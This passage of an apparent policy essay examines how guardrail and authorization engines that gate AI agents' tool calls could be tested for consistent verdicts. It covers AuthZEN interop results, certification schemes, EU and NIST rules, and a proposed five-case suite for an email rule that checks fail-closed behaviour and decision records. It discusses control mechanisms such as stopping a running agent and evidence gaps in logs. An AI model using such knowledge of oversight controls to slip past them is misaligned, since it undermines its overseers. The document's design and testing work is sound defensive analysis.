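In AuthZEN's first interoperability test, nine companies, including Axiomatics, Cerbos and Thales, all succeeded on one shared scenario, a to-do list application (OpenID Foundation, *AuthZEN Work Group Announces Authorization Interop Results*). Another round followed at a Gartner conference in December 2025. In January 2026, OpenID Foundation members approved the final Authorization API 1.0 specification by 81 votes to one, with 25 abstentions (*Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026).

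These results show that products from competing vendors can answer the same authorization requests for a simple application. Whether one policy file would work in every product wasn't tested, because AuthZEN has no policy language and each vendor had to supply the rules in its own form.

The group ran into this problem when it began to plan a certificate. Testing verdicts requires every decision point to have the same policy and data. The group's notes, *Certification Progress*, contrast this with OpenID Connect certification, where a sign-in can be tested with any user account. The group had not yet decided whether to require vendors to load a fixed set of rules.

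AuthZEN Working Group's *Meeting Notes 2026-01-29* (2026) sketch what such a test could look like. Under a policy that lets Alice view record 123, a request to check whether she can view it must return "true", even if the tester adds extra properties to the request or reorders its parts. The working group's earlier notes, *wg meeting 20251016* (2025), record that somebody still needed to write negative tests. In March 2026 the scenario was awaiting feedback from the foundation's certification team, according to Olivier's *Proposed agenda for March 5th, 2026* (2026).

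Even a finished certificate would leave the host some freedom. The reply to a request can contain extra information alongside "true", and a host that doesn't understand this information may either reject the decision or go ahead. Gazitt and colleagues leave the format of the extra information to implementers. Two hosts could receive the same approval with the instruction "remove the access key first", and one could block the message while the other sends it with the key still included.

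AuthZEN has also begun to standardize how hosts describe an action. *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) announces two drafts that specify how to turn a Model Context Protocol call into an authorization request. For example, a tool's author can declare that the argument `customerId` becomes the identity of the resource. Every gateway that follows the declaration should then send the same request, which would remove one of the main sources of divergence. Data may still be missing, however. The agent's identity is optional in the announcement's example, so a rule about particular agents may still have no identity to check.

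### Certificates, drafts and government rules

AIUC-1, a certificate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers an agent product as a whole. Auditors review the vendor's controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. This may well expose a guardrail that doesn't work. But they assess one product with its own policy, so a buyer can't learn from the certificate whether another engine would reach the same verdicts.

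Other proposals rely on vendors to report their own conformance. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) defines five levels of conformance and requires every implementation to publish its level at a public web address. The paper presents this as a way for partners to verify each other, but the published level is a statement by the party being checked.

Several people have posted Internet-Drafts on the subject. Anyone can post one, it expires after six months unless renewed, and an individual draft carries no endorsement from the Internet Engineering Task Force. Abak (2026), in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, covers attempts to stop or restrict a running agent. It distinguishes whether a component decided on the instruction and sent it, whether the target received and applied it, and whether the agent stopped. Logs often merge these five facts. The draft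 excludes policy languages, so it doesn't address verdicts. *AI Governance Verified* (2026) describes attestations about an organisation's governance but excludes the scoring method.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks (Article 9), keep logs (Article 12) and make human oversight possible (Article 14). A provider that follows a European harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers, and for most high-risk uses the provider assesses its own compliance. Microsoft matches its Baseline level to Articles 9 and 12 and its Standard level to Article 14 in a table it calls "indicative", and leaves the legal judgment to the customer's lawyers. None of these articles requires a comparison of engines, so two engines could both keep the required logs even if one allowed the request with "5000" tokens and the other denied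 it.

In the United States, NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative supports the development of standards but doesn't certify engines. Such standards become binding only when a law, contract or purchasing rule adopts them, as a government rule once did for SQL. Turning a broad framework into rules about tool calls also takes a good deal of interpretation, so two careful companies could follow the same framework and write different rules before any engine runs them. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), for example, identifies runtime controls that would serve the aims in public descriptions of NIST and ISO frameworks, but presents the result as an interpretation rather than a clause-by-clause mapping.

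### Six ways to make engines agree

| Option | What it offers | Main weakness | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better text only | fixed answers, or choices that vendors must document | nobody checks the engines | the C standard |
| Voluntary public suite | anyone can check any engine | vendors can ignore it | web-platform-tests |
| Suite tied to a trademark | a commercial reason to pass | works only if buyers look for the mark | Certified Kubernetes |
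| Legal duty with outside assessors | covers every vendor in the market | cost, and delays to updates | FIPS 140 |
| One shared engine | the same logic everywhere | shared bugs, and hosts can still send different input | the Rust core of the Agent Control Specification |
| Executable formal model | an expected answer for any input | the model can be wrong, and it leaves out the host | Cedar's model in Lean |

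Improving the specification's text has to come first, because a test can't require a result that the text doesn't define. This is also the option that takes the least work. Section 5.3 of the Policy Engine draft needs perhaps one more sentence, stating that a value of the wrong type leads to a denial. Experience with the Model Context Protocol suggests that writing tests is one of the better ways to find faults in the text.

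A formal model describes the rules precisely enough for a computer to run them. It could produce far more expected verdicts than people could write, though someone still has to check the model itself. It suits engines that follow a fixed procedure but doesn't help with a guard model that reads prose.

A shared engine makes the most sense inside one company, which can choose the same software for its gateway and its coding agents. Requiring one across a whole market would give the engine's owner control over everybody's policies and remove the independent implementations that reveal unclear text.

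A standard can use independent assessors without a law requiring them. The OpenID Foundation has relied on self-certification for years, and it announced in *Leading organisations join OIDF independent conformance test program* that it would add independent testing in the second quarter of 2026. A guardrail standard could likewise accept self-tests for ordinary products and require testing by an outside laboratory where a wrong verdict could cause serious harm.

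### The case for making tests compulsory

Published support for shared tests is easy to find, though it mostly stops short of calling for a law. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) calls test suites, interoperability events and certification the "immediate requirement" for agent protocols, so that a label such as "MCP-compatible" covers the software's behavior as well as its syntax. Carleton (2026), in *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*, argues that shared tests prevent whole categories of bugs and improve security by simulating attacks. The case for compelling vendors to pass such tests has three main parts.

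Buyers can compare prices and features, but they won't discover from a demonstration that one engine ignores a prohibition when a field is missing, so vendors who handle such cases well get little credit. A free public test suite seems to solve this for large customers without a mandate, since they can run it themselves or read someone else's results, as they already can with JSON Schema's public reports. Smaller customers probably won't run anything, and if the report about Agent2Agent is accurate, its official kit has done little for the services people actually use. As a compromise, a law could require vendors to publish their results, including failures, without requiring them to pass.

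Publication does less to protect people outside the transaction. When an engine wrongly allows an email, the harm may fall on a customer whose records leaked and who had no say in which engine the company bought. This seems the strongest argument for a legal minimum, because neither the buyer nor the seller bears all the harm from the error. Liability for the leak could instead give the company a reason to choose well, but it works poorly if nobody can reconstruct why the engine allowed the email, so even this alternative needs a standard for records.

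Vendors also gain from lock-in, because a company with 500 rules in one vendor's dialect will hesitate to switch. OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN shows enterprise readiness at Gartner IAM Summit* (2025) quotes Gartner's advice to adopt standards such as AuthZEN "to reduce vendor lock-in". *HGC* (2026) proposes a conformance suite for a related problem, changing the provider of the agent itself. The suite covers what the organisation must keep through the change, such as its evidence and its control over actions whose outcome is still unknown.

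However, competing vendors joined AuthZEN voluntarily, which suggests that compulsion isn't always necessary. Newer companies in particular have good reason to make switching easier. But voluntary cooperation has so far gone furthest where vendors give up the least. AuthZEN standardises the request that a host sends to an engine, not the policy language. A customer who changes vendors can therefore keep the host's code but still has to translate the 500 rules, which is probably the more expensive part.

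### The case against

A mandate could freeze standards before they are ready. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) say agent software is in an experimental phase like those that preceded Kubernetes and POSIX, the standard that made programs portable between versions of Unix. They consider this phase productive because it reveals which ideas matter, and they note that POSIX followed a decade of research. They also want the field to move past this phase and agree on precise meanings, so supporters of a mandate can cite them too. The danger is immediate for Microsoft, whose documents list two incompatible sets of verdicts. A law that adopted either set would make users of the other non-compliant.

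In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect in August 2026, partly because the supporting standards were late.

Agent safety standards should make very little compulsory, because nobody knows yet which interception points or verdicts agent software will need in five years. But access control systems have always had to deal with missing fields and server outages, so a requirement to define and test the result in those cases would survive most changes in agent frameworks. Requirements can also begin as recommendations, as in the Kubernetes AI programme. The Model Context Protocol project tests its libraries against a fixed release of its suite, so new tests don't immediately change a library's grade.

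Vendors will also game the tests. Browser makers did it with Acid3, and a guardrail vendor under legal pressure would have a stronger motive. This does little harm if the engine is deterministic and the tests are sound. The scoring is a greater risk. If ten tests out of fifty require a denial, an engine that allows everything scores 80%, which would be enough for Tier 2 if the Model Context Protocol's threshold applied to guardrails. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for agent infrastructure, has better rules. Success in one test can't offset a failure in a mandatory one, and no one may claim conformance for anything untested. It also requires tests in which unauthorised material must be rejected without side effects. Generating fresh inputs would also make the answers harder to memorise.

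The third objection is that certification shuts out small projects. An independent programmer can't pay for an accredited laboratory, and Microsoft's Advanced level requires evidence from special hardware. But the cost comes mainly from assessors and legal work, and much less from running tests. The OpenID Foundation lets anyone run its new tests for digital wallets for free and charges a modest fee only to those who want to self-certify, according to *OpenID4VP and OpenID4VCI conformance tests are complete and open for self-certification* (2026). One small Model Context Protocol project published its results in *Conformance evidence* (2026), with the exact version of the test program and the time of each run, and described them as evidence and "not certification". A mandate that accepted this kind of record would exclude few people, while one that required a laboratory for every release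 would probably leave the market to a handful of large companies.

Finally, customers may take a certificate as proof that an agent is safe, although a conformance suite doesn't test the policy itself. Microsoft's conformance page may add to some of this confusion, because it opens by asking whether a company can prove "the agent was governed" and then lists articles of the AI Act. Disclaimers are the usual remedy, but buyers skip them. A narrower label might work better, such as "Passed five cases for outside email, fail-closed setting, hook and gateway only." It would be awkward on a website, but hard to mistake for a promise that the agent is safe.

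These objections are much stronger against compulsory certification of whole products than against a short compulsory test suite with public results. Such a suite is also the part of a mandate that helps buyers most.

### A minimum suite for one rule

For example, a rule might allow an agent to send email only to addresses at corp.example. The email tool has a required list of addresses, `to`, and an optional list, `cc`. The specification (or the policy, if the specification leaves this to policy authors) requires a refusal when a required field is missing, a value has the wrong type, or no valid verdict arrives.

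| Case | Tool call | Required verdict | Does the mailer run? | Required record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, inside | `to: ["bo@corp.example"]` | allow | once | the verdict, the recipient and the policy version |
| Normal, outside | the same, with `cc: ["customer@example.com"]` | deny | no | the verdict, the rule and the outside address |
| Missing | no `to` field | deny | no | the verdict and "required field missing: to" |
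| Mistyped | `to: "bo@corp.example"`, text instead of a list | deny | no | the verdict, with the expected and actual types |
| Failing | the first call again, with the decision point switched off | none, so the host refuses | no | a record from the host that no verdict arrived, and why |

The last two cases use permitted addresses so that the address itself can't cause a denial. With an outside address, an engine that silently converted the text to a list would still deny the email, and the tester would learn nothing about how it handles types. Similarly, a refusal when the server is down shows that the outage caused it only if the same call would otherwise have gone through. The first case omits `cc`, so it also catches an engine that treats every absent field as an error and blocks ordinary mail.

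An engine that denies everything would get the right verdict in four of the five cases, so all five must be mandatory. The tester should then repeat the first two cases, once with an irrelevant field added and once with the fields in a different order, as AuthZEN's notes suggest, and the results must not change.

As in Oathpost's tests, each run should go from the tool call to a stand-in for the mailer and record the request in between, so that the suite catches a host that drops the `cc` list. In the failing case, the decision point is off, so the host has to produce the record. Shaw uses the term "evidence gap" for a call without any decision record, and the defect in Oathpost's hook could leave only a count of such gaps. That would fail this test, because an investigator couldn't match a count to an email.

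With the repetitions, there are nine runs for each interception point, or 36 for the four in Oathpost. Shaw measured median decision times of 39.5 to 91.8 milliseconds on a laptop, so the 36 decisions would take about two seconds, plus any waiting for timeouts. Running time is therefore no reason to skip such a suite, and a vendor could run it on every release.

The meaning of the test results depends on who supplies the policy. If the specification defines a policy language, every engine should load the identical file. If it defines only the messages, as AuthZEN does, each vendor has to write the rule in its own language and will do so carefully. A Cedar vendor would choose the `unless` wording that denies the email when the domain is missing. A pass then shows only that the engine can enforce the rule, and a customer who writes the more obvious version could still see the email go out.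 The vendor should publish the policy file it used so that customers can copy it.

For a guard model, the same five cases are only a useful first check. The host can still enforce the last three itself, because it doesn't need a language model to detect a missing field, a value of the wrong type or a server that is down. Testers would have to expand the first two into hundreds of varied emails and rerun them whenever the model changes.
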